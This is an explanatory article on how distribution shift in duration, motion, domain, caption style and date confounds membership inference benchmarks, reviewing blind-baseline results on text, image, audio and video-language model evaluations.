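# Confounders in membership inference evaluations: duration, motion, domain and caption style

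## What a membership inference test compares

A membership inference attack guesses from a model's behaviour whether a given item, such as a patient record, news article, photo or video clip, was in the model's training data. An item that was in the training data is called a member, and any other item is a non-member. The technique began outside machine learning, when Homer and colleagues introduced it under the name of tracing attacks for statistics computed from genomic data, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, recounts in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems.

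Training lowers a model's error on the training items, a number called the loss, and models often end up doing slightly better on those items than on comparable new ones. Membership inference attacks exploit this difference. The simplest attack, which *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) credits to Yeom and colleagues, flags an item as a member if its loss is below a threshold. Later attacks are more elaborate, but most still compare a score for each item with a threshold. An attacker who sees only a model's written answers has to compute that score from the text, for instance from how closely a generated caption agrees with a reference caption.

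*Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, CNIL, gives the example of a company that trains a network to recognise household appliances from electricity readings. If only a few of the training households own a certain appliance, the network may be much more confident about those households than about others with the same appliance, and that extra confidence reveals which households were in the training data.

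Privacy researchers care about membership inference because membership alone can reveal sensitive information. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) give the example of a model trained only on the records of patients with HIV or cancer, where anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set also learns the diagnosis. They doubt that such attacks threaten privacy much under realistic conditions, partly because the guesses are seldom certain enough. Regulators also use the attacks to audit models. The board of EU data protection authorities, the EDPB (2024), lists membership inference in an opinion on AI models as one of the tests an authority may weigh when a developer says its model is anonymous and so falls outside data protection law. The board adds that passing a test is evidence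 of resistance to that attack only.

Rights holders may also want to use membership inference. More than one hundred pending lawsuits allege that generative AI infringes copyright, according to *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026), and many developers do not disclose their training data. A film library that can query a model but cannot inspect its training data might hope to learn from the outputs whether the model was trained on its clips. Developers can use membership inference to check whether test questions leaked into training data or whether a model has really unlearned something, according to *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024).

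### How to score an attack

To test an attack, an evaluator runs it on known members and non-members and checks how well the scores separate the two groups. Here is a made-up set of ten video clips, five from each group, sorted by score.

| Clip | Group | Attack score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | member | 0.95 |
| 2 | member | 0.80 |
| 3 | non-member | 0.75 |
| 4 | member | 0.70 |
| 5 | non-member | 0.60 |
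| 6 | member | 0.55 |
| 7 | non-member | 0.45 |
| 8 | member | 0.40 |
| 9 | non-member | 0.30 |
| 10 | non-member | 0.20 |

The most common summary is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Five members and five non-members make 25 pairs. Clips 1 and 2 each score higher than all five non-members, clip 4 scores higher than four, clip 6 higher than three and clip 8 higher than two. The member scores higher in 19 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0.76.

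The other usual summary is the true positive rate at a low false positive rate: the share of members that the attack catches when it wrongly flags only a small fixed share of non-members, such as 1% or 5%. With five non-members the smallest steps are zero and 20%. If the evaluator allows no false alarms, the threshold has to sit above clip 3, and the attack catches clips 1 and 2, or 40% of the members. One false alarm lets the threshold drop below clip 3 and brings in clip 4, for 60%. (To measure anything at 1%, an evaluator needs at least a hundred non-members, and in practice many more, since a single odd clip would otherwise decide the result.)

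Two attacks with the same AUC can differ in how many members they identify without false alarms. Suppose another attack ranks the clips in this order: one non-member, four members, one non-member, one member, three non-members. Its AUC is also 19 out of 25, but its most confident guess is wrong, so it identifies no members when no false alarms are allowed. Carlini et al. prefer the low-false-alarm measure because AUC averages over every threshold, including ones that would flag most non-members, whereas a privacy attack harms the few people it identifies with confidence.

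How low the false positive rate must be depends on how rare members are. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate clips are members, and that an attack catches 5% of members at a 1% false positive rate. It flags five members and nine non-members, so about two thirds of the flagged clips are not members. Jebreel and colleagues want at least 95% of flagged items to be members when one candidate in ten is a member, which requires the attack to flag members at at least 171 times the rate at which it flags non-members. Missing a member can be the worse mistake in some uses, such as copyright enforcement and dataset cleaning. For these, *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes measuring the share of non-members that the attack correctly identifies while missing only a small share of members.

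### The comparison that would show memorisation

A high AUC shows that the scores separate the two groups. It does not yet show why. People usually want to read it as evidence of memorisation, meaning a change in the model's behaviour on an item that was caused by training on that item. Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, and before them Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, write this as a difference between two outcomes for the same item:

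memorisation of item x = score of x under a model trained with x − score of x under a model trained without x

Lawyers often define memorisation more narrowly. For Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, a model has memorised a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. An item can measurably change a model's behaviour while being far from reconstructable, so a successful membership attack is at most evidence that the item was used in training and doesn't establish that the model contains a copy.

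Clip 2 in the table scored 0.80. If the developer repeated the training run without clip 2 but kept everything else the same, and the clip then scored 0.78, memorisation would account for 0.02 of its original score. The remaining 0.78 would come from what the clip is like and what the model can do in general. The clip's length, subject and caption cannot explain the difference, because they are the same in both runs.

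A finished model either trained on a clip or did not, so nobody can observe the same model in both conditions. Researchers can get round this by training many models on different random subsets of a collection, then comparing the models that had an item with those that lacked it, as *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) does. Lesci and colleagues point out that averaging over many training runs measures how much a type of model tends to memorise an item, which may differ from what one particular model did. According to Even and colleagues, the standard procedure requires hundreds or thousands of retrained models. That is infeasible for a large commercial system, and an outside auditor usually lacks the training data anyway.

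### What evaluations usually compare

Most evaluations of large models therefore keep one model fixed and compare items that were in its training data with items that were not.

In Carlini and colleagues' formal version of the test, a challenger draws a training set from a data source, trains a model on it, and tosses a coin to decide whether the attacker receives an item from the training set or a fresh item from the same source. The two groups of items therefore differ only in membership, apart from chance. A held-out split, meaning items from the same collection that the developer kept out of training, comes close to this arrangement and can be a good substitute for it.

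Many large models have no such split. Das and colleagues report that evaluators instead tend to pick members from sources they know or suspect the developer used, then look for non-members that seem similar. With text, the members are often documents from before the model's training cut-off and the non-members are documents from after it. The two groups then differ in date as well as membership, and probably also in topic and style.

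A covariate is a measurable property of an item, such as its duration, amount of motion, source or caption length. Distribution shift is any systematic difference between the member and non-member sets other than membership itself. A confounder is a covariate that differs between the two sets and also affects the attack score. Both conditions are necessary. If members and non-members have differently formatted file names but the model never receives the file name, the difference is harmless. Clip length may strongly affect the score, but if both sets have the same mix of lengths, it adds variation to the scores without favouring either set.

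In the table, the members average 0.68 and the non-members 0.46, a gap of 0.22. Now bring in the quantity nobody observed, the average that the same five members would have scored if the model had not trained on them. Adding and subtracting it splits the gap in two:

observed gap = membership effect + covariate effect

- membership effect = members' average score − the average they would have scored untrained
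- covariate effect = the average they would have scored untrained − non-members' average score

The membership effect is average memorisation. The covariate effect is how far apart the two groups would have been anyway. The same ten scores fit any of these splits:

| Members' average if untrained | Membership effect | Covariate effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 0.68 | 0 | 0.22 |
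| 0.30 | 0.38 | −0.16 |

The row with 0.68 describes a model that memorised nothing and an attack that only separates one kind of clip from another. In the row with 0.30, the members were the harder clips, and the comparison hides more than a third of the memorisation. The ten scores fit every row equally well. More clips would make the 0.22 more precise, since chance also contributes to a gap between small groups, but they would not show how much of it comes from memorisation and how much from differences between the clips.

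An evaluator needs information beyond the scores to choose between the rows. One option is matching, which estimates the missing average from non-members that resemble the members. This requires two assumptions. The first, which Even and colleagues call overlap, is that such non-members exist. It fails if every member is a film clip and every non-member is a home video. The second is that the covariates used for matching capture every difference between the sets that affects the score, which the scores cannot confirm. A simpler check is a blind baseline, a classifier that tries to separate members from non-members using only the items, without access to the model. If it succeeds, the sets differ, though not necessarily in a way that affects the attack score.

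### Four covariates in video

A video language model takes a video and a text prompt and produces text, such as a description of the clip. A text-to-video model generates a video from a text prompt. Both are usually trained on clips paired with text, so the clip and the text can each introduce a difference between members and non-members.

Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models* that many video language models sample a fixed number of frames, so the gaps between frames grow with the length of the clip. Sixteen frames are half a second apart in an eight-second clip but seven and a half seconds apart in a two-minute clip, where a brief but important event can fall between two of them. The model's description is then likely to be vaguer and to vary more between queries, whether or not the clip was in training. If the members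 are short and the non-members long, a score based on the quality or stability of captions will favour the members.

Researchers usually measure motion with optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves between frames. A clip of a parked car looks nearly the same in every frame, while a clip of a basketball fast break changes a lot from one sampled frame to the next. Song and colleagues expect captions of clips like the fast break to be less stable. A text-to-video model would probably also have a higher loss on the fast break, because there is more to predict.

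**Domain** is an item's source and type of content. Suppose a developer trains mostly on stock footage, which is steady, well lit and shows one subject at a time. The model will tend to handle any stock clip, even one it never trained on, better than a shaky YouTube video with jump cuts and on-screen text. An evaluator who uses stock clips as members and YouTube clips as non-members will see a gap between the two groups. This gap is easy to mistake for memorisation because it does come from training. But removing any single stock clip from the training set would hardly change it, so it is part of the covariate effect.

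**Caption style** is the length, wording and level of detail of the text paired with the clip. One dataset might describe a scene as "a dog runs on a beach", while another might use sixty words to describe the dog's colour, the light and the movement of the camera. If the attack score is the similarity between the model's description and the reference text, a model that usually writes long descriptions will score higher on clips with long references, even clips it was not trained on.

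Measuring only the most confident guesses does not remove these confounders. Suppose the members include some three-second, almost motionless clips and the non-members include none. Those clips may get all the top scores, giving the attack a high true positive rate with no false positives even if the model memorised nothing. A change of source also often changes duration, motion and captions together, so matching members and non-members on duration alone may leave much of the difference in place.

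## Text benchmarks that can be solved without the model

The blind baseline dates to June 2024, when Das and colleagues tried to solve eight published membership inference benchmarks without the model. Their classifiers used only the text, or the captions where the benchmark contained images, and on all eight they beat the best published attack, which had access to a trained model. Around the same time, other groups noticed that the members and non-members in one popular benchmark, WikiMIA, came from different years. Das and colleagues found that the problem was much more widespread.

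They give three reasons why the two sets differ. Members and non-members may date from different periods. Evaluators who try to repeat the developer's data collection may do it slightly differently. Even when the two sets look alike on average, a few unusual items can still reveal membership.

### Guessing from dates and words

WikiMIA takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023, so it can test any language model trained in between. The simplest blind attack on it has three steps:

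1. Extract every date in the passage with a search pattern.
2. Find the latest one.
3. Guess "member" if that date is before 2023.

Guessing membership from the dates a text mentions works because texts rarely mention specific dates in the future, though it fails on recent pages that mention only old dates. At a 5% false positive rate, it catches 52.3% of members. The best published attack caught 43.2%.

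Das and colleagues then used a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a passage, ignores their order, and learns from labelled examples how strongly each word indicates a member or a non-member. They trained it on 80% of the passages and tested it on the other 20%, because a classifier can always find some combination of words that singles out the members it has already seen. It identified 94.7% of members.

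Another benchmark uses scientific papers from arXiv. The members are all the arXiv papers in RedPajama, an open collection of training text, and the non-members are papers from March 2023, just after the collection ends. Choosing the nearest month was meant to keep the difference in dates small, but the members still include papers that are many years old. The papers' source files refer to other works by short keys that often contain a year. Das and colleagues used these years to guess that a paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. This rule identified 10.6% of members with no false positives, while the best attack identified 5.9% at a 1% false positive rate.

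These are the scores from the March 2025 revision by Das and colleagues, with AUC on a scale from 0 to 1 and true positive rates in per cent:

| Benchmark | Main difference between the sets | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | event pages before 2017 / after 2022 | true positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | older books / books from 2023 on | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
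| Temporal Wikipedia | before March 2020 / after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | before July 2020 / August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all papers against one month | all earlier papers / March 2023 | true positives at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against one month | February 2023 / March 2023 | true positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
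| LAION-MI | original English captions / machine-translated captions | true positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | books added to the site before / after February 2019 | true positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of the margins are too small to mean much, and the two "temporal" benchmarks are close to ties. On BookMIA, the classifier may partly have recognised authors and the names of their characters, since passages by the same author could appear in both its training and its test data. When Das and colleagues put each author's passages in only one of the two sets, the blind AUC fell to 0.803, which is still far above chance but below the best attack's 0.880.

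The one-month arXiv benchmark reduces the date shift by taking members from February 2023 and non-members from March. Neither the attack nor the blind rule then gets far above the 1% that guessing would give. A little of the shift remains because research topics change quickly. Papers from March were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released on 14 March, or a formatting command for a conference with a deadline that month. The narrow date range also means that the benchmark tests attacks on only a very narrow slice of the training data.

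### Imperfect copies of the training data

The Gutenberg benchmark consists of books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Members are books the library added before February 2019, and non-members are books it added later. To limit confounding by publication date, both sets include only books first published between 1850 and 1910.

Members and non-members were matched by publication date, but not by the date the library added each book. At some point Project Gutenberg changed the preface it adds to each book, and links that used to end in ".htm" now end in ".html". Using only the first 1,000 characters of each book, a blind attack caught 55.1% of members at a 1% false positive rate, about three times the 18.8% caught by the best attack with model access. Formatting was not the only difference, because the blind attack still caught 16.6% when run on the text of the books themselves,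 slightly less than the attack with model access.

The June 2024 version of the paper includes one more case, which Das and colleagues left out of the revision. It is their closest case to the problem of caption style in video. The benchmark, Multi-Webdata, tested attacks on image models trained on CC12M, a collection of captioned images from the web. The non-members came from three other collections, and the benchmark's creators argued that all four were samples of the same thing, captioned images on the web. Das and colleagues trained a bag-of-words classifier on the captions alone, and it caught 75.7% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Picking out telltale phrases raised this to 83.5%, compared with 40.3% for the best attack. Each collection's captions were chosen and cleaned differently, which was enough to tell the collections apart.

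### Outliers that survive matching

LAION-MI was designed with more effort than most benchmarks to remove such differences. It tests attacks on an image generator trained on LAION, a very large set of web images with mostly English captions. Its non-members come from a sister collection with captions in other languages, which were machine-translated into English. Images below a quality threshold were dropped, as they had been for LAION. A classifier was then trained to tell the two sets of captions apart, and only a subset on which it struggled was kept. The two groups overlapped closely when plotted.

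Das and colleagues looked for captions that remained unusual. The non-breaking space, an invisible character that often gets copied along with web text, had a rate of 0.30% among members and 0.00% among non-members, because the translation model cannot produce it. Two Russian letters were also several times more common among members, probably because LAION's language filter let through captions that were only mostly English. These are tiny numbers, so the blind attack adds many such clues together:

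1. On 80% of the data, list every sequence of one to five characters.
2. For each sequence, work out the share of members and the share of non-members that contain it.
3. Pick the sequence with the highest ratio between the two shares, then the next best, and stop when the chosen sequences together flag 1% of non-members.
4. On the remaining 20%, guess "member" for any caption that contains at least one of the chosen sequences.

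This caught 8.9% of members, and the best attack on the image generator caught 2.5%. (For longer texts, the same procedure works with words in place of characters.)

AUC would barely have shown this. If 80 of 1,000 members contain a character that none of 1,000 non-members contain, and the other 920 members are indistinguishable from non-members, a classifier that ranks the 80 first and orders the rest at random gets an AUC of 0.08 × 1 + 0.92 × 0.5 = 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. At a 1% false positive rate, it catches all 80 plus about 1% of the other 920, for 89 members or 8.9%, nearly nine times the chance rate.

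Matching two sets on their averages, or even making them hard for a classifier to separate overall, therefore protects the AUC much better than the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. A few odd items can distort the second measure more than the first, and the second is the one Carlini and colleagues prefer.

### Newer benchmarks, images and audio

Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2026) extended the check to later benchmarks and to images in *FiMMIA*. They used word counts for text and simple statistics for images, such as colour histograms, textures and small recurring patterns. They trained a small classifier on these features using four fifths of the items and tested it on the rest, rotating through five splits.

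They deliberately avoided extracting features with large neural networks. Such networks are very good at telling datasets apart, so a high score from one would be less surprising. Success with simple statistics is therefore a stronger result.

| Benchmark | Best published attack (AUC) | Blind classifier (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA-hard (text) | 0.640 | 0.577 |
| WikiMIA-24 (text) | 0.998 | 0.999 |
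| VL-MIA, 32-token texts | 0.962 | 0.849 |
| VL-MIA, 64-token texts | 0.993 | 0.955 |
| VL-MIA, Flickr images | 0.942 | 0.991 |
| VL-MIA, Flickr-2k images | 0.740 | 0.986 |
| VL-MIA, Flickr-10k images | none reported | 0.993 |
| VL-MIA, DALL-E images | 0.840 | 0.999 |
| LAION-MI images, true positives at 1% false positives | 2.42% | 1.11% |

VL-MIA is a benchmark for models that take both images and text. On all of its image sets, colours and textures separate members from non-members almost perfectly. The published attacks beat the blind baseline, which doesn't use the model, on three of the four text sets, but the baseline still scores very high on two of those three.

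On LAION-MI, the blind classifier catches 1.11% of members from the images, where chance is 1%, but Das and colleagues caught 8.9% from the captions. Emelyanov and colleagues' conclusion that only LAION-MI is mostly unaffected therefore holds for its images but not its captions. An attack that uses both is exposed to whichever is worse, so an evaluator has to check both.

The project also released a blind baseline for audio, based on features such as loudness, pitch and tempo. In their introduction, Emelyanov and colleagues promise one for video too, but the features they describe cover only images and audio, and none measure duration or motion. At the time they knew of no common benchmark for either audio or video. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) later reported in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* that blind classifiers separate the training and test portions of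 common audio datasets with an AUC close to 1. Held-out splits can therefore be confounded too, because a dataset's official test portion may come from different speakers or recordings than its training portion.

For their own attack, Emelyanov and colleagues used random splits. They also changed the detector's task to comparing the same kind of item under a model fine-tuned on the data and under one that was not, so the items alone cannot reveal the answer. The average AUC was 0.89 for images, 0.88 for video and 0.81 for audio. The detector could still be picking up the fine-tuned model's general improvement on that kind of item, as well as its memorisation of single items.

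### How to read a blind score

Das and colleagues conclude that the existing evaluations "tell us nothing about membership leakage". This seems right as a judgment of the evaluations. If a classifier that never uses the model scores 0.99, an attack that scores 0.84 on the same items may be responding to dates or formatting, and its score can't rule this out.

Losing to a blind classifier does not show that an attack detects nothing. The blind classifiers learn from labelled members and non-members of the same benchmark they are tested on, whereas many attacks only compare a score with a threshold. An attack that picked up faint but real traces of memorisation might reach 0.60 and lose badly to a word counter. *Unpacking multimodal data leakage*, a post by one of the researchers behind *FiMMIA*, addresses a version of this objection, that the model may have memorised the data even where a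 blind baseline does well. It replies that the attack's score is then no longer evidence either way.

Even a very large shift may barely affect an attack's score. In *Leak It* (2026), a blind word classifier reached an AUC of 0.970 on WikiMIA, but an attack that tested whether the model could reproduce a passage's true continuation scored 0.52. A high blind score is a reason to distrust a high attack score, but it doesn't measure how much of that score comes from the shift.

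Beating the blind baseline doesn't prove memorisation either. On the 32-token VL-MIA texts, the best attack scored 0.962 and the blind classifier 0.849. The blind classifier only counts words, while the attack uses a large model whose loss also depends on grammar, style and subject. A stronger blind classifier might therefore close the 0.113 gap. Das and colleagues say they did not try to make their classifiers optimal, so their scores are a lower limit on how separable the sets are.

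It is more informative to test the attacks on data where blind classifiers fail. *CheckMIABench* (2026) does this with a cleaned split of the Pile, a public text collection, and the Pythia language models trained on it. Three kinds of blind classifier, each trained on 4,000 members and 4,000 non-members, found no signal. None of the published attacks reached an AUC significantly above 0.5 on any model from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Larger models may memorise more, but the result makes it likely that much of the performance of similar attacks on shifted benchmarks came from the shift.

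A split within one collection also needs checking. *Leak It* tested MIMIR, a benchmark that draws both members and non-members from the Pile, and found that guessing from dates scored close to chance but a word classifier reached 0.646. Something other than date separates the two sets, possibly filtering applied to only one of them.

Some evaluators now set a limit on the blind score before examining any attack. This is a classifier two-sample test. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), all six comparisons between members and non-members from different text collections exceeded the limit, with blind AUCs of about 0.95. Comparisons within a single collection had blind AUCs between 0.48 and 0.54, and the paper bases its main conclusions on those. Passing the test is evidence only about the features available to the classifier, as the images and captions of LAION-MI show.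 Das and colleagues prefer that evaluators use models with a random training split from the start.

*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, replaces the blind classifier with a blind model. The evaluators run the same attack on the same items against a model trained on entirely different data, and count only the accuracy above that level as a sign of membership. This baseline is closer to the score the members would have had if the target had not trained on them, because difficulty and style affect the two models' scores in roughly the same way. But if only the target trained on a lot of similar material, the excess accuracy will reflect its familiarity with the domain as well as any memorisation.

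## Image benchmarks before and after balancing the two sets

Vision-language models take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. The first membership inference benchmark for them was VL-MIA, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*. It contains two sets of images, and a classifier can sort the images by colour and texture alone.

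In the Flickr set, the members are 300 photos from MS COCO, a collection of Flickr photos that many of these models train on. The non-members are 300 photos uploaded to Flickr from January 2024 onwards, after the release of the models under test. In the DALL-E set, the members are web images that three open models all trained on. Li and colleagues made the non-members by giving a caption of each member image to DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which generated a new picture of the same subject.

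Their attack asks the model to describe an image. It then feeds the image, the instruction and the description back in, and records how the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) at each position. The measure of spread is the Rényi entropy:

H_α(p) = log(Σ p_j^α) / (1 − α)

Here p_j is the probability of token j, and α controls how much weight the most likely tokens get. The entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token, and log n when it gives n tokens equal probability. Li and colleagues expect a model to be more certain about images it was trained on. Their attack, MaxRényi-K%, therefore averages the highest K% of the entropies and flags the image as a member if the average is low.

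The best version reached an AUC of 0.743 against LLaVA 1.5 and 0.795 against MiniGPT-4, both open models, on the Flickr set. The highest score, 0.815, came from GPT-4 on 200 images from the DALL-E set. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so outsiders can't confirm that it included the supposed members. Li and colleagues write that GPT-4 had probably not seen the member data, presumably a slip for the non-member data. They found the DALL-E set harder than the Flickr set on open models, and attributed this to the paired subjects. But the DALL-E set was much easier on GPT-4, where the best Flickr score was 0.630.

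### A two-sample test on the images alone

Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *OpenLVLM-MIA*, checked VL-MIA with a classifier two-sample test. It works like this:

1. Pass every image through DINOv2, a vision network that learned from images without captions. It turns each image into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Scale every list to the same length.
2. Divide the images into five groups, each with the same proportion of members.
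3. Train a logistic regression on four of the groups. It learns a weight for each of the 768 numbers and combines them into a probability that the image is a member. A penalty on large weights limits overfitting.
4. Score the images in the fifth group, then rotate until every image has a score from a classifier that did not train on it.
5. Compute the AUC of these scores.
6. Shuffle the member and non-member labels 1,000 times and compute the AUC each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions do as well as the real labels, chance is an unlikely explanation.

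Step 4 matters even more here than it did for word counts, because 768 weights can fit almost any labelling of 600 images.

On the Flickr set the AUC was 0.949, and the classifier caught 81.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate. On the DALL-E set the AUC was 0.729, below the 0.815 that Li and colleagues reported for GPT-4 on the same set, so this test alone does not show that the images could explain their best result.

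The gap probably comes from the choice of features. Six months earlier, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*, had tried other blind classifiers on VL-MIA. They trained EfficientNet-B0, a small vision network, on half the images and tested it on the other half. Another classifier used an object detector to count the objects in each picture. For the DALL-E set, they also split each picture into ten bands of detail, from coarse shapes to fine texture, and gave a linear classifier the strength of each band.

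| Features of the blind classifier | Flickr set (AUC) | DALL-E set (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 embeddings | 0.949 | 0.729 |
| EfficientNet-B0, trained on the images | 0.991 | 0.874 |
| Counts of 1,203 kinds of object | 0.820 | 0.532 |
| Strength of ten bands of detail | not reported | 0.996 |

The COCO half of the Flickr set dates from before 2014. The other half is more than a decade newer and shows more man-made objects. The DALL-E pictures show the same subjects as their partners, so counting objects barely helps tell them apart. Their fine texture is different, though, and ten texture features separated them better than 768 features from DINOv2.

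To find out whether the attacks rely on the same differences, Zhu and colleagues compared the DALL-E pictures with the recent Flickr photos. Both sets contain only non-members. On four open models, MaxRényi-K% applied to the instruction tokens separated the two sets with AUCs between 0.799 and 0.905. The whole gap is therefore a covariate effect, and it is as large as the scores that people had taken for evidence of membership.

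### Rebuilding the benchmark

Miyamoto and colleagues then built a replacement, OpenLVLM-MIA, with 6,000 images. They also had to build a model. LLaVA 1.5 gets its image features from CLIP, whose training images OpenAI has not disclosed, so nobody can be sure which images are non-members. Their version, OpenCLIP-LLaVA, uses an open copy of CLIP that trained on a public dataset. (Its language model, Vicuna, descends from Meta's Llama 2, whose training text is not public. That does not affect the labels, because Llama 2 trained on text only.)

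Models of this type train in three stages, each on different data. The vision encoder learns to turn images into embeddings, the projector learns to convert those embeddings into a form the language model can use, and instruction tuning teaches the whole system to answer requests about images. The benchmark has 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members for each stage.

| Training stage | Source of members | Source of non-members | Blind AUC | Attack AUCs |
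|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | LAION-2B-en, 2.32 billion image-text pairs | COYO-700M, a web crawl from about the same time | 0.554 | 0.450–0.526 |
| Projector | LLaVA-Pretrain, 558,000 pairs | COYO-700M | 0.583 | 0.407–0.513 |
| Instruction tuning | LLaVA-Instruct, 665,000 conversations | its validation split | 0.515 | 0.484–0.527 |

The ten attacks are perplexity, which measures how improbable the model rates a text overall; three versions of Min-K%, which averages the lowest K% of the token probabilities; and six versions of MaxRényi-K%. Miyamoto and colleagues computed the scores separately on the image, the instruction, the description, and the instruction and description together, where the method allowed it, giving 36 results per stage. Across all stages, the best AUC was 0.527, and the best true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate was 7.8%.

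### Scores below chance

Miyamoto and colleagues conclude that the attacks do no better than random guessing. That fits the instruction-tuning stage but not the whole table. If an attack score carries no information, the AUC on m members and n non-members varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

√((m + n + 1) / (12 × m × n))

With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the standard error is 0.013, so about 95% of chance results should fall between 0.475 and 0.525. The instruction-tuning results stay close to this range, and a top score of 0.527 is unremarkable among 36 attempts. But in the projector stage, perplexity and the three versions of Min-K% scored between 0.407 and 0.414 on the instruction tokens, about seven standard errors below 0.5. Reversing the attack's predictions would turn 0.407 into 0.593, slightly above the blind classifier's 0.583.

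The lowest attack AUC also falls further below 0.5 as the blind AUC rises above it. It is 0.484 where the blind AUC is 0.515, 0.450 where it is 0.554, and 0.407 where it is 0.583. By the authors' test, the difference between members and non-members is statistically significant in the vision encoder and projector stages but not in instruction tuning. The authors suggest that the projector scores are low partly because the projector is a small part of the model. That could explain scores near 0.5, but not scores well below it.

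The low scores could also be a real effect of membership. The instruction is the same for every image, something like "Describe this image in detail". Li and colleagues, who also saw AUCs below 0.5 on instruction tokens, suggested that a model trained on an image is more likely to start describing it right after the word "Describe". The rest of the instruction would then get a lower probability for members than for non-members, the opposite of what the attack assumes.

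When Zhu and colleagues compared two groups of non-members, perplexity on the instruction tokens scored between 0.349 and 0.417, so differences between images can produce the reversal without any membership. On COCO photos from a standard training and test split, the same score was between 0.493 and 0.553, and the reversal was gone. Leftover shift between the two sets is therefore the likelier cause in OpenLVLM-MIA, though settling the question would require a model that had not trained on the projector images.

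A shift in this direction can also hide memorisation, so the best evidence that the attacks fail comes from the instruction-tuning stage, where the blind classifier could barely separate the two sets.

### Duplicates and weak memorisation

To make sure the non-members were outside the training data, Miyamoto and colleagues compared MD5 hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, but a resized or re-saved copy has a different one. Web collections contain many such copies, so some of the COYO-700M "non-members" may be images that the vision encoder trained on. In *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*, Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2023) compared image embeddings instead of files when they looked for non-members for a model trained on LAION. They rejected about 75% of the candidates as possible duplicates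 of training images, though their threshold was deliberately strict and many of the rejected images were probably not duplicates.

Mislabelled images pull the AUC towards chance. If a share d of the non-members are really members, and the attack's true AUC is A, then

measured AUC = (1 − d) × A + d × 0.5

If A were 0.60 and half of the non-members were mislabelled, the benchmark score would be 0.55. Mislabelling can't explain the scores near 0.5 in the instruction-tuning stage as easily, because the non-members there come from a held-out split of the same dataset.

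The benchmark also has no case in which an attack should succeed. Each LAION image was one of 2.32 billion, and later training on other data may have overwritten any trace it left. If the model memorised almost nothing, a good attack and a bad one would both score 0.5. Miyamoto and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one 7-billion-parameter architecture and no attacks with access to the model's internals, yet they conclude that practical membership inference is "nearly impossible". Their results support this for attacks on output probabilities against this kind of model, but provide little evidence about models that train on the same images many times.

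### Training and test splits of public datasets

Zhu and colleagues balanced their sets differently, using public datasets that already had training and test portions and that developers had used for training. They used COCO for all four models, and added three datasets of questions about charts, documents and infographics for LLaVA-OneVision and three sets of charts, diagrams and tables for Molmo. They aimed for 300 members and 300 non-members per dataset.

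The remaining shift was measured with EfficientNet-B0 and with a ratio called WiRED, which divides the distance between members and non-members by the distance between two random halves of the members. A value near 1 means the two sets are no further apart than two samples of the same set. VL-MIA's Flickr and DALL-E sets score 2.10 and 3.00. The new sets score between 0.94 and 1.25, and their blind AUCs are between 0.484 and 0.577.

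On the COCO set, every attack on every model scored between 0.455 and 0.568. LLaVA-OneVision had reached 0.955 on VL-MIA's Flickr set with MaxRényi-K% on the description, and here the same score was 0.568. On the model-specific sets the highest AUC was 0.587, on the infographics. That set also produced the lowest, 0.393, again for perplexity on the instruction, and it has the highest WiRED ratio. (The link between leftover shift and reversed scores is not perfect. The blind AUC was just as high on Molmo's tables, but perplexity on the instruction scored 0.510 there.)

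They also tested whether the attacks fail only because they have too little access to the model. They trained classifiers on its internal activations, which an outside auditor could never do, and most still scored below 0.65. They estimated that even an ideal classifier would get 20–30% of images wrong. But they got similar figures from the features of a network that had trained on none of the images, so the estimate mostly reflects something other than membership.

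Unlike Miyamoto and colleagues, they also looked for conditions in which the attacks work on balanced images:

- **Repeated training.** They fine-tuned LLaVA 1.5 for ten passes over the chart and document data. The attacks reached 0.61 on the charts and 0.65 on the documents.
- **The original text.** With the exact text that the model had trained on, instead of a description it generated itself, the AUC was between 0.75 and 0.79 after only three passes.
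- **Groups of images.** Averaging the scores of many images, all members or all non-members, gave a much higher AUC than scoring single images.

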